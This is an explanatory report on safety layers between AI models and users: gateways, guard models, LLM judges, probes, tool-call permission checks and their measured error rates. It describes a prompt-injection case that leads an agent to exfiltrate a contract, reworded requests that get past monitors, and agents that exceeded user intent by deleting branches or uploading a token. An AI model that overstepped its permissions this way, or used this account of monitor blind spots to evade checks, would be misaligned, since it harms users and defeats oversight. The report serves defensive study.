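# Safety layers between AI systems and their users: will they become reliable and common, or split into proprietary variants?

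## What is a safety layer between an AI system and its user?

An intermediary safety layer is software that sits between an AI model and the person or program using it, or between an AI agent and the tools it calls. It can check, change, block or record what passes between them, but it doesn't alter the model itself. Examples include a filter that withholds a chatbot's answer if it explains how to build a weapon, and a server that removes card numbers from a question before it leaves the company.

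The names for these products are inconsistent. An AI gateway is a proxy, a server that relays requests to one or more models so that a company can handle access, routing, checks and logs in one place. *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (2026) defines an AI gateway as a product that handles routing, limits, logging and caching, and need not inspect the content of messages. It separates gateways from "guardrails" (constraints on what a model may do, built from templates, filters or validation) and adds a product type of its own, but acknowledges that the terms overlap.

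The older word for software in this position is middleware. At the 1968 NATO conference on software engineering, d'Agapeyeff drew a pyramid with the computer's control programs at the bottom, application programs at the top, and "what I call middleware" just under the applications. His users needed it because the manufacturers' routines for tasks like file handling did not suit them. By the 1990s the word mostly meant software that connects the parts of an application spread over several machines. *Network Policy and Services* (Aiken, Strassner and colleagues, 2000) reports that a December 1998 workshop placed middleware above the network's transport services and below the application. The participants found no core set of services that every application needed, and many of the application builders insisted on a way to bypass the middleware. *What is an AI gateway?*, a page by Chrystal R.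 China for IBM, still calls the AI gateway a "specialized middleware platform".

### One request through a gateway

The payments company PayPal runs a gateway for its own staff and products. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes it in enough detail to trace a single message through it. Suppose an employee asks an internal support tool to draft a reply to a customer's complaint.

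1. The tool sends the request to the gateway with an internal credential tied to the employee. It never holds the model vendor's key, so a leak from the tool exposes no vendor account.
2. The gateway checks who is calling and which model the request names. It refuses if this person may not use that model or has spent the allowance for it. A forbidden model and a nonexistent one produce the same "not found" reply, so nobody can use the error messages to discover hidden models.
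3. Where the use case calls for it, pattern rules and a detection model inside PayPal's network search the text for personal and payment data. Depending on the policy, the gateway then blocks the request, masks the sensitive parts, or swaps each value for a realistic stand-in of the same format.
4. The gateway adds the vendor's credential, translates the request into the vendor's format and sends it on.
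5. The model's answer comes back in small pieces. The gateway translates each piece, counts the tokens (the word fragments by which vendors bill) and puts the original values back where it had used stand-ins.
6. When the answer ends, the gateway prices the request and writes a log entry with the caller, the model, the token counts and the cost. Refused and interrupted requests get an entry too.

By default, nothing checks the content of the answer on its way back to the user. The gateway translates and counts it, and Sasidharan and colleagues list further safety and quality controls as work in progress. A filter for harmful output would belong at step 5, but it would be awkward there because the user may read the first half of an answer before the filter has checked the second. *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall* puts the ability to cut off a streaming answer among the later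 steps for a regulated institution, well after the baseline it sets for an ordinary company chatbot.

Access control adds little delay. In a benchmark against a simulated model that took 110 milliseconds to respond, the gateway added a median of 4 milliseconds, and 11 at the 99th percentile. The benchmark covered only the core path of authentication, model lookup, credentials and rewriting, so it doesn't show how much delay a content check would add.

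A gateway also lacks some information wherever it sits. Apache APISIX's *AI Gateway Infrastructure*, a guide from an open-source gateway project, points out that many AI risks arise outside the network hop. If an application fetches a document that the user had no right to see and pastes it into the prompt, the gateway receives only the prompt. It can't check whether the user was allowed to see the document, or whether the model's answer is true, unless another trusted component supplies the evidence.

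### One action through a tool gateway

An agent is a model running in a loop. At each step, it reads its context, proposes an action, and gets the result back as new context for the next step. The proposal is a structured call that names an operation, such as sending an email, and its parameters. A tool gateway is a proxy between the agent and its tools that decides whether each call may run. Many gateways use MCP (Model Context Protocol), an open protocol that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to tools and data.

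Suppose an agent is asked to summarise a confidential contract in which an attacker has planted an instruction to email the contents to an outside address. The model follows the instruction and proposes the email. In the design described in *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), the call first reaches an enforcement point, which holds it while a decision point compares it with a signed record of the session. That record contains what the agent may access, the task the user declared, the remaining budget and what the agent has already done. The session allows both reading confidential documents and sending external mail, but the combination is on a list of prohibited pairs, so the gateway refuses the call and the mail server never receives it. If the gateway had allowed the call, the mail server would have run it and the result would have gone back into the agent's context.

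Some calls should be held for human review rather than allowed or blocked automatically. In *Mandato* (2026), a design for a proxy between agents and MCP servers, the proxy holds certain calls until a human confirms them and shows the reviewer each call next to the clause of the agent's mandate that triggered the hold. The tool servers accept connections only from the proxy, since an agent could otherwise bypass it by contacting them directly.

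Safety training is different from a safety layer. In safety training, a developer adjusts the model's internal parameters so that it tends to refuse harmful requests. A company can also write an instruction into the prompt, such as "always ask before deleting", which the model will usually follow but which cleverly placed text may override. Muruaga argues that neither is equivalent to a check outside the model, because an outside check still holds when the model has been fooled.

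He tested this without relying on the model's judgment. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, the test harness inserted the attacker's call directly, as if the model had given in completely. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted attacks, the layer cut the rate of data theft from between 75% and 100% to zero in all four domains. The accompanying proof holds only if the operator has listed every dangerous combination, and attacks that manipulated records or settings rather than stealing data still succeeded in 12.1% of cases, down from 90.5%. The layer also reduced usefulness on the benchmark's tasks by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other. Muruaga says the design does not try to solve alignment. It limits which actions an agent can take and combine, but the agent can still choose a bad action from among the permitted ones.

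### Who runs the layer

Four parties can run a safety layer. The model developer, which trains the model, can filter everything that passes through its own service, but not the traffic to copies of an openly released model that others host. The platform, which hosts models and sells access to them, can offer a layer to its customers. Amazon's AgentCore is one of seven tool gateways that *GatewayBench* (2026) compares. The deployer builds the product that users see. PayPal is one example, but deployers can be much smaller. *Policy-Governed LLM Routing with Intent Matching for Instrument Laboratories* (2026) describes a university gateway where instructors decide how to modify students' prompts and the system logs every turn.

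The user is the fourth, and the least common. The closest precedent comes from social media. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal: Middleware Could Give Consumers Choices Over What They See Online* presents a plan by Francis Fukuyama and colleagues to have competing companies filter search results and feeds to each user's taste, in place of moderation by the large platforms. "Middleware" has a second meaning there, a layer that the user picks. A user could in principle pick a chatbot filter in the same way.

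One company may fill several of these roles. PayPal reaches Claude and Gemini through Google's cloud platform and also hosts open models in its own network. A request from PayPal to Claude could pass through safety layers run by PayPal, Google and Anthropic, each with different information. PayPal knows what data the task involves and where the employee making the request sits in the reporting chain. A developer lacks that information but can see the same suspicious pattern across many customers.

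### What reliable means

People call a layer reliable for three reasons that have little to do with each other.

The first is that the layer makes few errors. Its miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it stops. Either rate alone is nearly useless, since a layer that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero.

Availability is the share of time the layer is working. PayPal reports 99.999% on an internal indicator, which would allow about five minutes of outage a year. When a check is unavailable, the system must either refuse traffic (fail closed) or pass it unchecked (fail open). PayPal fails closed for access and data protection and fails open for usage metrics. High availability is not evidence that the layer's verdicts are correct. Sasidharan and colleagues say that the model that detects sensitive data varies in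 accuracy by type of data, and that it reduces exposure but offers no guarantee.

Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the layer itself. Muruaga bases his guarantees on the assumption that an attacker cannot compromise the decision point, the enforcement point, the signed policy or the audit store. A real operator has to make that assumption true. PayPal's gateway handles the credentials for every model provider the company uses, which makes it a high-value target, as Sasidharan and colleagues acknowledge.

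### Universality, openness and manageability

Universality has two separate parts. Coverage is the share of AI use that passes through some safety layer, and commonality is the share of safety layers that use the same interface and rules.

Coverage can be 100% while commonality is zero. Suppose a bank, a hospital and a law firm each send all their AI traffic through a safety layer. The bank wrote its own, the hospital rents one from its cloud platform and the law firm bought a third product. The hospital's staff find a kind of patient record that their layer misses, and they write a rule for it. The law firm also holds medical files, but it can't use the rule because its layer uses a different rule format and sorts harms into different categories. A supplier that sells an assistant to all three has to connect it three times.

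Agents can also share a tool interface without passing through a safety layer. Before MCP, according to *Governed MCP* (2026), each agent framework had its own tool interface, and tool authors wrote an adapter for each one. MCP replaced those with a single interface where a gateway can be placed. But the specification doesn't require an application to run a safety check before it calls a tool.

A company can measure its safety layer's coverage as the share of model calls on its providers' bills that also appear in the layer's log. The remaining calls bypassed the layer. This measure misses employees' use of private accounts, which doesn't appear on company bills. Commonality can be measured as the share of layers that accept, unchanged, a rule set and a client program written for another layer.

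A safety layer is open if outsiders can read, implement, test and help govern its specification, code and rules. A fair measure of openness is how many working versions outsiders have built from the published specification alone. Using open-source components is not enough to make a layer open. PayPal's engineers built their gateway on Envoy, an open-source proxy, and write its policies for Open Policy Agent, an open-source decision engine. But the policies name PayPal's leaders, budgets and business units, so they would not make sense anywhere else.

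Manageability is whether the people responsible can configure, update, audit, repair and switch off the layer at a cost they can afford. APISIX's checklist for buyers includes whether operators can identify the active configuration and return to a known-good version. The key measure is how long this takes after a bad rule goes live. Cost matters as much as speed. PayPal can try a new rule in "shadow" mode, where the gateway logs what the rule would have blocked but blocks nothing, and if an update fails, the last good version stays in force. Few laboratories could maintain PayPal's gateway, which has roughly 52,000 lines of code and another 35,000 or so of tests. The university gateway can also change policy without a restart.

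### The possible outcomes

The possible outcomes range from convergence to a split into proprietary variants. If safety layers fully converge, most AI use passes through one, and the layers share an open interface and at least a core of common rules. Outsiders test them, and they make mistakes and break down rarely enough that operators leave them switched on. If the layers split, each has an interface, categories or rules that belong to one company and do not transfer to another's product. Just as much AI use might pass through a layer, but a deployer that changed supplier would have to start again with new rules and new tests, and companies' error rates would be hard to compare.

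Mixed outcomes are also possible. The layers might share an interface while each vendor keeps its rules private. They might converge for tool calls, where MCP already supplies a common form, but stay separate for judgments about text. Or everyone might end up using one company's layer, which would make it common but barely open.

Converters, programs that translate between incompatible interfaces, could also make the split bearable. PayPal's gateway handles five general message formats. Translating directly between every pair would take 20 one-way converters, so its engineers translate each format to and from a single internal one, which takes five two-way converters. This works because the formats describe much the same things, such as messages and tool calls. Two vendors' definitions of "harmful" may not match as closely, so converting one vendor's verdicts into the other's would sometimes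 involve guesswork.

Companies could also converge on the same safety layer without it being reliable. If most of them used the same layer with the same rules, a gap in those rules would affect them all at once.

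## How does a layer decide what to let through?

Each check in a safety layer evaluates a piece of text or a proposed action. Some checks return a yes or no, while others return a score that the operator must convert into a yes or no. Most layers combine several kinds of check because the careful ones take more time and computing power than the crude ones.

### Rule layers

A rule layer compares text with fixed patterns. A payment card number has a known length and format, so a rule can find one without interpreting the message. Help Net Security's *Traefik Triple Gate gains parallel safety pipelines* relays a gateway vendor's claim that such checks take under a millisecond and call no outside service.

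Rules make mistakes when a decision depends on meaning. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) gives the example "How can I not bomb the test at school?", which a rule against the word "bomb" would stop. The same rule would miss a harmful request in words that nobody had listed. Agents' actions are even harder to judge by rules. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested 847 rules on records of coding agents at work. The rules caught 86% of the runs in which the agent did something harmful, but more than three-quarters of their alerts came while the agent was still doing harmless work. Language models had generated the records from 127 patterns of real incidents, so the records are tidier than real logs.

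### Guard models and LLM judges

A guard model learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard set the pattern in 2023, and Cloudflare's gateway uses a later version. Liao's *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* describes how the gateway sends each prompt to the guard model, which labels it by hazard category. The operator chooses whether to ignore, flag or block each category. When a user asks how to steal company data undetected, the guard model labels the prompt "non-violent crimes" and the gateway returns an error. The main model never receives the prompt, so the customer doesn't pay for any of its tokens. If the prompt passes, the gateway can check the answer the same way.

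Other guard models output a score. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) introduces ResponseGuard, which takes the request, the answer and any image together and outputs the probability that the answer is harmful. It is fast because it runs in a single pass and writes no text.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a weakness of this approach is that the guard model never sees the policy. The model infers what is allowed from labelled examples, so if the operator changes the policy, someone has to gather new examples and retrain it.

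An LLM judge gets the policy as text, alongside the content it has to classify. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way, so a games forum could write a rule about posts on cheating and apply it without any training. The model reasons through the policy in writing before giving a conclusion, which takes time and computing power. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) lists low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort, and in some launches OpenAI has spent as much as 16% of its total compute on safety reasoning. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform the judge.

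Written reasoning may not improve the verdict. On answers, Na's guard scored 77.3 on F1, a measure that combines misses and false alarms, against 76.6 for a somewhat larger guard that reasons first and takes about 150 times as long. When he made the reasoning guard generate its reasoning again, only 2.5% of its verdicts on text changed. On users' requests, the reasoning guard scored higher, 78.7 to 75.9, mostly because of images. But these guards had learned fixed labels, so the comparison doesn't test a judge's main attraction, which is that it can apply a newly written policy.

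Judges block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones, and a stronger model doesn't necessarily fix that. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Google's Gemini models pick out requests for help with cyberattacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly stopped 14% of harmless security questions and missed 8.6% of short attack requests. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped 6.7% of the harmless questions but missed 16% of the attack requests.

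### Reading the model's own signals

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that uses these activations as input. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability.

A probe needs very little extra computation because it reuses activations the model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token. But only whoever runs the model has access to its activations, so a deployer that rents a model through an ordinary interface can't add a probe.

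A probe's accuracy depends heavily on how it combines its scores for individual tokens. Kramár and colleagues hid harmful requests in very long prompts made mostly of code. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of them, because a few harmful lines barely change the average. One that took the highest scores missed none, but it flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. They settled on a design that averages scores within ten-token windows and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of the harmful requests and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts. Probes can also be oversensitive to particular subjects. Cunningham and colleagues found that theirs flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did.

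### Permission checks on tool calls

The layer has to determine whether this user allows the agent's action in this task. The simplest check looks for the tool's name on a list. The next simplest examines the arguments, for instance whether a refund is below a limit. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) describes a design, tested inside a working business application, in which each action has a written contract that specifies its fields, their types and who may use it. Code checks all of this before anything changes, so the decisions are exact and take little compute.

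They are exact only about what the contract covers. With the new layer's safeguards switched off, the agent twice changed the wrong record in 25 trials. The user had permission to change that record and the request was well formed, so the application's own checks let it through. Sohail and Haider's remedy is to have the system ask which record the user meant and a person confirm sensitive actions.

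Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company's coding agent combines fixed permissions with case-by-case judgment. Tools that only read files are allowed automatically. So are edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them through version control. Everything else, such as shell commands and web requests, goes to an LLM judge, which receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the tools' output so that neither a persuasive agent nor a planted instruction can sway the judge. As a result, the judge can't tell whether the agent looked up the name of a job it is about to delete or made it up.

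The traditional last resort is to ask the user, who knows what they wanted but soon stops reading the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company paid 1,053 testers to do coding tasks and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time, while the LLM judge blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic ran the study itself, on a feature it was about to turn on by default. The testers also had no projects of their own at stake, so people protecting their own production database may do better. Users also seem to pay more attention when there is more to think about, since they rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed.

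### Where to set the threshold

A layer that scores messages needs a threshold, the value at which it acts. Suppose a guard model scores messages from 0 to 1 and the operator blocks everything above 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.9 blocks fewer harmless messages but lets more harmful ones through, and lowering it to 0.2 does the reverse. Reducing both errors at once takes a better check, because moving the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other.

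One way to choose a threshold is to fix the rate of false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues set several of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats, and compared how much harmful material got past each. Another way is to weight each type of error. Kramár and colleagues picked the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses, and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions that resemble attacks. One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counted as much as ten points of misses. These weights reflect a judgment about what matters, and a laboratory working with dangerous pathogens might reasonably choose others.

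A threshold can also miss its intended catch rate when the traffic changes. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), a detector with a threshold meant to catch 80% of hijacked agents caught 68% on the test data.

An LLM judge that answers only yes or no has no numeric threshold to adjust, so operators adjust the wording of its prompt instead. The prompt for the first stage of Anthropic's judge ends with an instruction to "err on the side of blocking".

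### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a layer checks one million requests, of which 100 are harmful. If it misses 10% of the harmful requests and wrongly stops 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, it stops 90 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the requests it stops are harmful.

If p is the share of requests that are harmful, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is p(1 − m) / (p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f). When p is tiny, this share depends mostly on f. Suppose 100 of every million requests are harmful, and a layer misses 10% of them and flags 1% of harmless requests. If the layer missed nothing, only 100 of its 10,099 flags would be correct. If it instead cut its false-alarm rate to 0.01% and still missed 10%, about 90 of 190 flags would be correct.

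Even an accurate check can raise mostly false alarms when bad cases are rare. Overlooking this is the base-rate fallacy, for which *PreAct-Bench* (2026) cites 1973 work by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky. The benchmark tests whether language models can predict an unethical action before an agent takes it. It assumes that 8% of cases are bad, which is generous, and asks models to miss at most 25% of them, with at least 70% of flags correct. None of the models met both targets.

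A detector with a respectable AUROC, a common summary score, can still raise mostly false alerts. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it doesn't reflect how rare bad cases are. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* examines a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. If 2% of runs are attacks, the detector raises 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If 0.1% are attacks, about one alert in 250 is right. The share of correct alerts also depends on the kind of harmless runs. At the 2% rate, 11.7% of alerts were right when all the harmless runs were ordinary, and 3.9% when all of them resembled attacks.

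*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), on estimating how much content on a platform breaks its rules, reports that experts who review false alarms usually find material that nearly breaks the rules. Reviewers may learn something from such cases, but a user whose request the layer has refused still gets no answer.

### A second look at the flagged cases

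The usual remedy is to send flagged requests to a slower, better check instead of refusing them. In the worked example, this second check would run on 10,089 requests, about 1% of the traffic, so it can cost far more per request. The example assumes that it wrongly clears a tenth of the harmful requests it receives.

| | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
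| First check alone | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Second check clears 95% of false alarms | 81 | about 500 | 14% |
| Second check clears 99% of false alarms | 81 | about 100 | 45% |

The last row shows the result if the second check did as well on flagged cases as the first did on all traffic. It rarely will, because the harmless requests that reach it already look suspicious, and the two checks may make the same mistakes. The middle row is close to what Anthropic measured for its coding agent, where the first stage gives a one-word verdict and the second reasons about whatever the first flags. The second stage cut the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by staff, but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but treated something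 the user had said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" does not authorise overwriting the project's history.

Misses add up in this arrangement because the second stage never checks anything the first one clears. Operators can compensate by setting the first threshold low, since a false alarm there uses only a little extra computing. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues tried on a month of real traffic to Claude, a probe checked every exchange and passed about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. A weighted sum of the two scores then determined the outcome, and the system would have refused 0.05% of requests. It needed about a fortieth of the computing used by the team's earlier design, which ran one larger classifier on every exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described the first version of this defence, which added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal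 rate and 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model.

Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. A low probe score lets the request through, a high one blocks it, and Gemini decides the cases in between. The combination made fewer weighted errors than either part alone, although the margins of error overlap. It sent about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash and cost roughly a fiftieth as much as using Flash for everything. OpenAI's first stage is a small classifier that picks out anything about biology or self-harm, whether or not it is harmful. The reasoning judge then decides whether it breaks the policy.

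### Checking an answer while it streams

A layer that checks a finished answer can examine the whole text and withhold all of it. If the answer is streamed, the layer must either make the user wait until the end or judge incomplete text.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two answers that open with the same harmless words before one turns harmful. If the training data labels each answer only as a whole, ordinary training pushes the probe towards giving the shared opening an intermediate score. Their method gives very little weight to the places where the probe's score is low, so a harmless opening can keep a low score. It also averages scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd word doesn't get a whole answer classed as harmful.

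Repeated checking creates more chances for a false alarm. If a guard model checks an answer after each of 20 sentences, and each check independently has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 2% of harmless answers will be cut off. In practice the checks won't be fully independent, because each one rereads the earlier sentences, but the rate per answer will still exceed the rate per check. Some guard models also intervene too early. In *NExT-Guard* (2026), people marked where the unsafe part began in 300 answers, and two existing streaming guards tended to step in before that point. *FreoStream* (2026) notes that a guard that judges a partial answer can block an answer the model would have finished safely.

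The layer also has to keep pace with the model. ResponseGuard checks the request and the answer so far at the end of each sentence, and stops the model when the score crosses the threshold. *SentGuard* (2026) holds text in a short buffer while it checks, so most of the checking happens while the model is writing the next part. Stopping unsafe answers early saved between 64 and 451 tokens on average across five sets of tests. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) divides the time a guard needs for one decision by the time the model needs for one token. If the ratio is below 1, the verdict arrives before the next token would reach the user. A guard that is fast enough for a large, slow model can therefore be too slow for a small, quick one.

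### Adding up the delays

Checks run in series add their delays, while checks run in parallel take as long as the slowest. Islam and colleagues measured about 70 milliseconds per input for a guard that answers in a single pass and about 9,360 for one that writes out its reasoning, both on the same type of processor. With a 1-millisecond rule layer in front, the three checks take about 9,431 milliseconds in series. In parallel they take about 9,360, which is hardly better because one check accounts for nearly all the time. Running checks in parallel helps more when their speeds are similar. Guards of 70, 90 and 100 milliseconds take 260 in series and 100 in parallel. But running in parallel also uses compute for every check on every request, including requests that a 1-millisecond rule would have blocked.

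If only 5.5% of requests go on to the slow reasoning guard, the average delay falls to about 586 milliseconds. Hardly any users wait close to the average, because nearly 95% wait 71 milliseconds and the rest wait more than nine seconds.

A layer can avoid the wait by checking output after releasing it. OpenAI sometimes runs its reasoning judge while the user is already reading and steps in if the judge flags a problem. This is tolerable for some text but usually not for tool calls, because the agent may have sent the email or deleted the database before the check finishes.

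## How often do the checks err, alone and combined?

The best guard model in a recent comparison missed about one harmful prompt in ten and flagged about one harmless prompt in eleven. Several others did far worse. Operators often respond by adding more checks, which helps a great deal unless the checks miss the same things.

### Eighteen guard models on one test

For that comparison, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, took 1,993 English and Chinese prompts from two public collections. The harmful prompts came from S-Eval, a test set that covers nine kinds of risk, and the harmless ones from WildChat. Four small open models responded to each prompt. Two had ordinary safety training and two were copies altered to rarely refuse, so the team got many harmful answers as well as refusals. All four models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the benchmark covers that reasoning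 too, because a model can work through a harmful plan in its reasoning and then refuse in its answer.

After dropping incomplete cases, the team had 5,000 sets of prompt, reasoning and answer. Three larger models voted on whether each part was safe. People reviewed the cases where no model in the majority could quote a passage to support its verdict.

The most balanced guard for each part made these errors:

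| Part judged | Most balanced guard | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | PolyGuard-8B | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| Answer | YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 10.6% | 14.8% |
| Reasoning | YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 13.7% | 15.8% |

Across all 18 guards, the average F1 was 75.8 on prompts, 70.5 on answers and 66.3 on reasoning. The reasoning average is only about 3 points higher than a program would score by flagging every text. About 46% of the reasoning texts were unsafe, so such a program would catch all the unsafe ones, be right in 46% of its flags and score about 63. Six of the guards scored clearly lower than that.

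The weaker guards make opposite kinds of errors. Google's ShieldGemma models and Meta's Llama Guard 2 produce far more false alarms than misses. Llama Guard 4, the larger Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, NemotronGuard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard mostly err by letting harmful text through. F1 scores can hide this difference. On reasoning, Llama Guard 2 scored 63.7 and the larger Llama Guard 3 scored 63.1, but a company that upgraded from the first to the second would probably get fewer complaints from users and more harmful output.

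Some of these errors are disagreements about policy. In one false alarm, gpt-oss-safeguard classified a general overview of investment products as unqualified financial advice, which a bank might want it to do.

The guards are also poor at explaining their verdicts. Three of them produce explanations, and the best scored under 15 out of 100 for overlap with the passages that justified the label. Four guards name the type of risk in a prompt. gpt-oss-safeguard did this best, with an F1 of 62.3, while PolyGuard-8B, the best at deciding whether a prompt was harmful, scored 16.6. In a gateway like Cloudflare's, where the operator chooses a different action for each category, a guard that spots a harmful prompt but puts it in the wrong category may trigger the wrong action.

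TRACE's ranking deserves some caution. The labels are mostly the majority vote of three models, one of them from the Qwen family, and the two guards in the table above are also built on Qwen models. Several of the people who made YuFeng-XGuard also made S-Eval, the source of the harmful prompts. A test with other prompts and human labels might reorder the top few guards, though neither fact shows that the ranking is wrong, and the gap between the top and the bottom is too large for these connections to explain. The leaders' scores would also drop against someone trying to get past them. On one group of disguised prompts, YuFeng-XGuard-8B's F1 on reasoning fell from 84.3 to 38.9, and PolyGuard-8B's from 82.6 to 15.3.

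Guards that also handle pictures, sound and video can flag inputs that contain nothing harmful. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on material from 37 sources. One test replaced the content with a blank image, a silent recording, an empty video or a repeated filler word, and the guards still flagged a substantial number of these inputs. Another paired harmless media with harmless sentences of a kind that often appears in attack data, and the guards reacted to the sentences. A guard can therefore score well on ordinary test cases partly by recognising features typical of test cases.

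### What does a monitor add to the model's own refusals?

A benchmark like TRACE gives a guard equal credit for every harmful prompt it catches. But most models refuse many harmful requests without a guard, and catching those requests adds no protection.

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) measured the two groups separately. Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks, sampled eight replies to each from Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model, and counted a request as answered if at least one reply complied. Gemma answered only 60 of the 647 requests in their original form. On such a test set, more than nine-tenths of a monitor's catches could be requests the model would not have answered anyway.

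To get a larger group of answered requests, Karne had a language model reword each one while keeping its aim the same. Models checked all the rewordings, and two people checked a sample. Gemma answered 340 of the requests in one version and 12 in another. Of the requests it refused in the version it answered least, it answered 344 in at least one other version. Two independent graders both found harmful content in its answers to 297 of these 344, so the model was not simply responding to a milder question.

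Karne then set seven monitors so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts. The table gives the results for the version that Gemma answered most often. Latent Guard, like the probes, reads the model's internal activations.

| Monitor | Share caught of the 307 refused requests | Share caught of the 340 answered requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% |
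| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% |

Every monitor did worse on the requests that mattered, but how much worse varies a lot, as does the protection each one adds. With no monitor, Gemma answers 53% of these requests. About 50% would still get an answer with Llama Guard 3 in front of it, and about 24% with gpt-oss-safeguard. So a monitor can more than halve the number of harmful answers or barely change it, and you can't tell which from its score on an ordinary benchmark.

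Surprisingly, the probes caught more of the requests the model refused than any text guard did, but fewer of the ones it answered than most text guards did. A probe uses the same internal signals that lead the model to refuse, so when those signals are weak, the model tends to answer and the probe tends not to flag the request. Probes take little compute, but this is a real drawback, at least for probes trained the way Karne trained these.

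Even with thresholds loosened until they flagged 10% of harmless prompts, the text guards passed more than a third of the 344 requests on average. Retraining worked better. After Qwen3Guard was retrained on several wordings of both harmful and harmless requests, it caught 89% of answered requests that it hadn't seen before, up from 24%. But it also flagged 9.4% of harmless requests that contain an alarming word, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, up from 0.4% before retraining. Karne tried the usual remedy of adding more safe examples that resemble harmful ones, but this wiped out the gains on other benchmarks.

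All seven monitors read only the request. A check on the answer would have read Gemma's harmful text, but Karne's results don't show how many of the misses it would have caught. The requests were single English messages, and most of the analysis used one model, although the main results held for a second.

### Figures from live products

Developers can measure their safety layers on real traffic, which outsiders never see. All the figures in this part come from Anthropic, and nobody outside the company can repeat the measurements.

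Cunningham and colleagues measured a flag rate of 0.05% on traffic to Claude, or one exchange in 2,000. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version added 0.38 percentage points of refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That is about 19 extra refusals, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6 points. The improvement is still probably real, since even 0.2% is four times the new rate of 0.05%.

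One in 2,000 is far lower than PolyGuard's false-alarm rate of one harmless prompt in eleven, but the two systems do different jobs. Anthropic's classifiers look only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while a general guard has to cover hate speech, privacy, bad medical advice and more. The 0.05% also counts correct flags along with mistaken ones, so it isn't strictly a false-alarm rate. And it doesn't measure how much the classifiers missed, because a harmful exchange that goes unflagged looks like any other in the log.

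The 17% miss rate of the LLM judge in Anthropic's coding agent comes from only 52 real actions, of which it missed about nine, so the true rate could be roughly 8% to 30%. According to the blog gu-log (2026), which relays results from the same evaluation, the judge missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out of the company.

The gap between 17% and 5.7% may come from the type of action. Anthropic's list of past incidents includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted a project's remote branches, and another that uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. In cases like these, the agent is trying to help and does something close to what the user asked for. Data theft is usually further from the user's request, so it should be easier to recognise.

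Anthropic says that the judge matched or beat manual approval on every measure it tested. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* quotes the company's caution that the judge is no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. These statements can both be true, because the testers who did so much worse than the judge in Anthropic's study were clicking through routine prompts, and the study didn't measure careful reviewers. The developer and blogger Simon Willison accepts that the judge is better than constant prompts, but points out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

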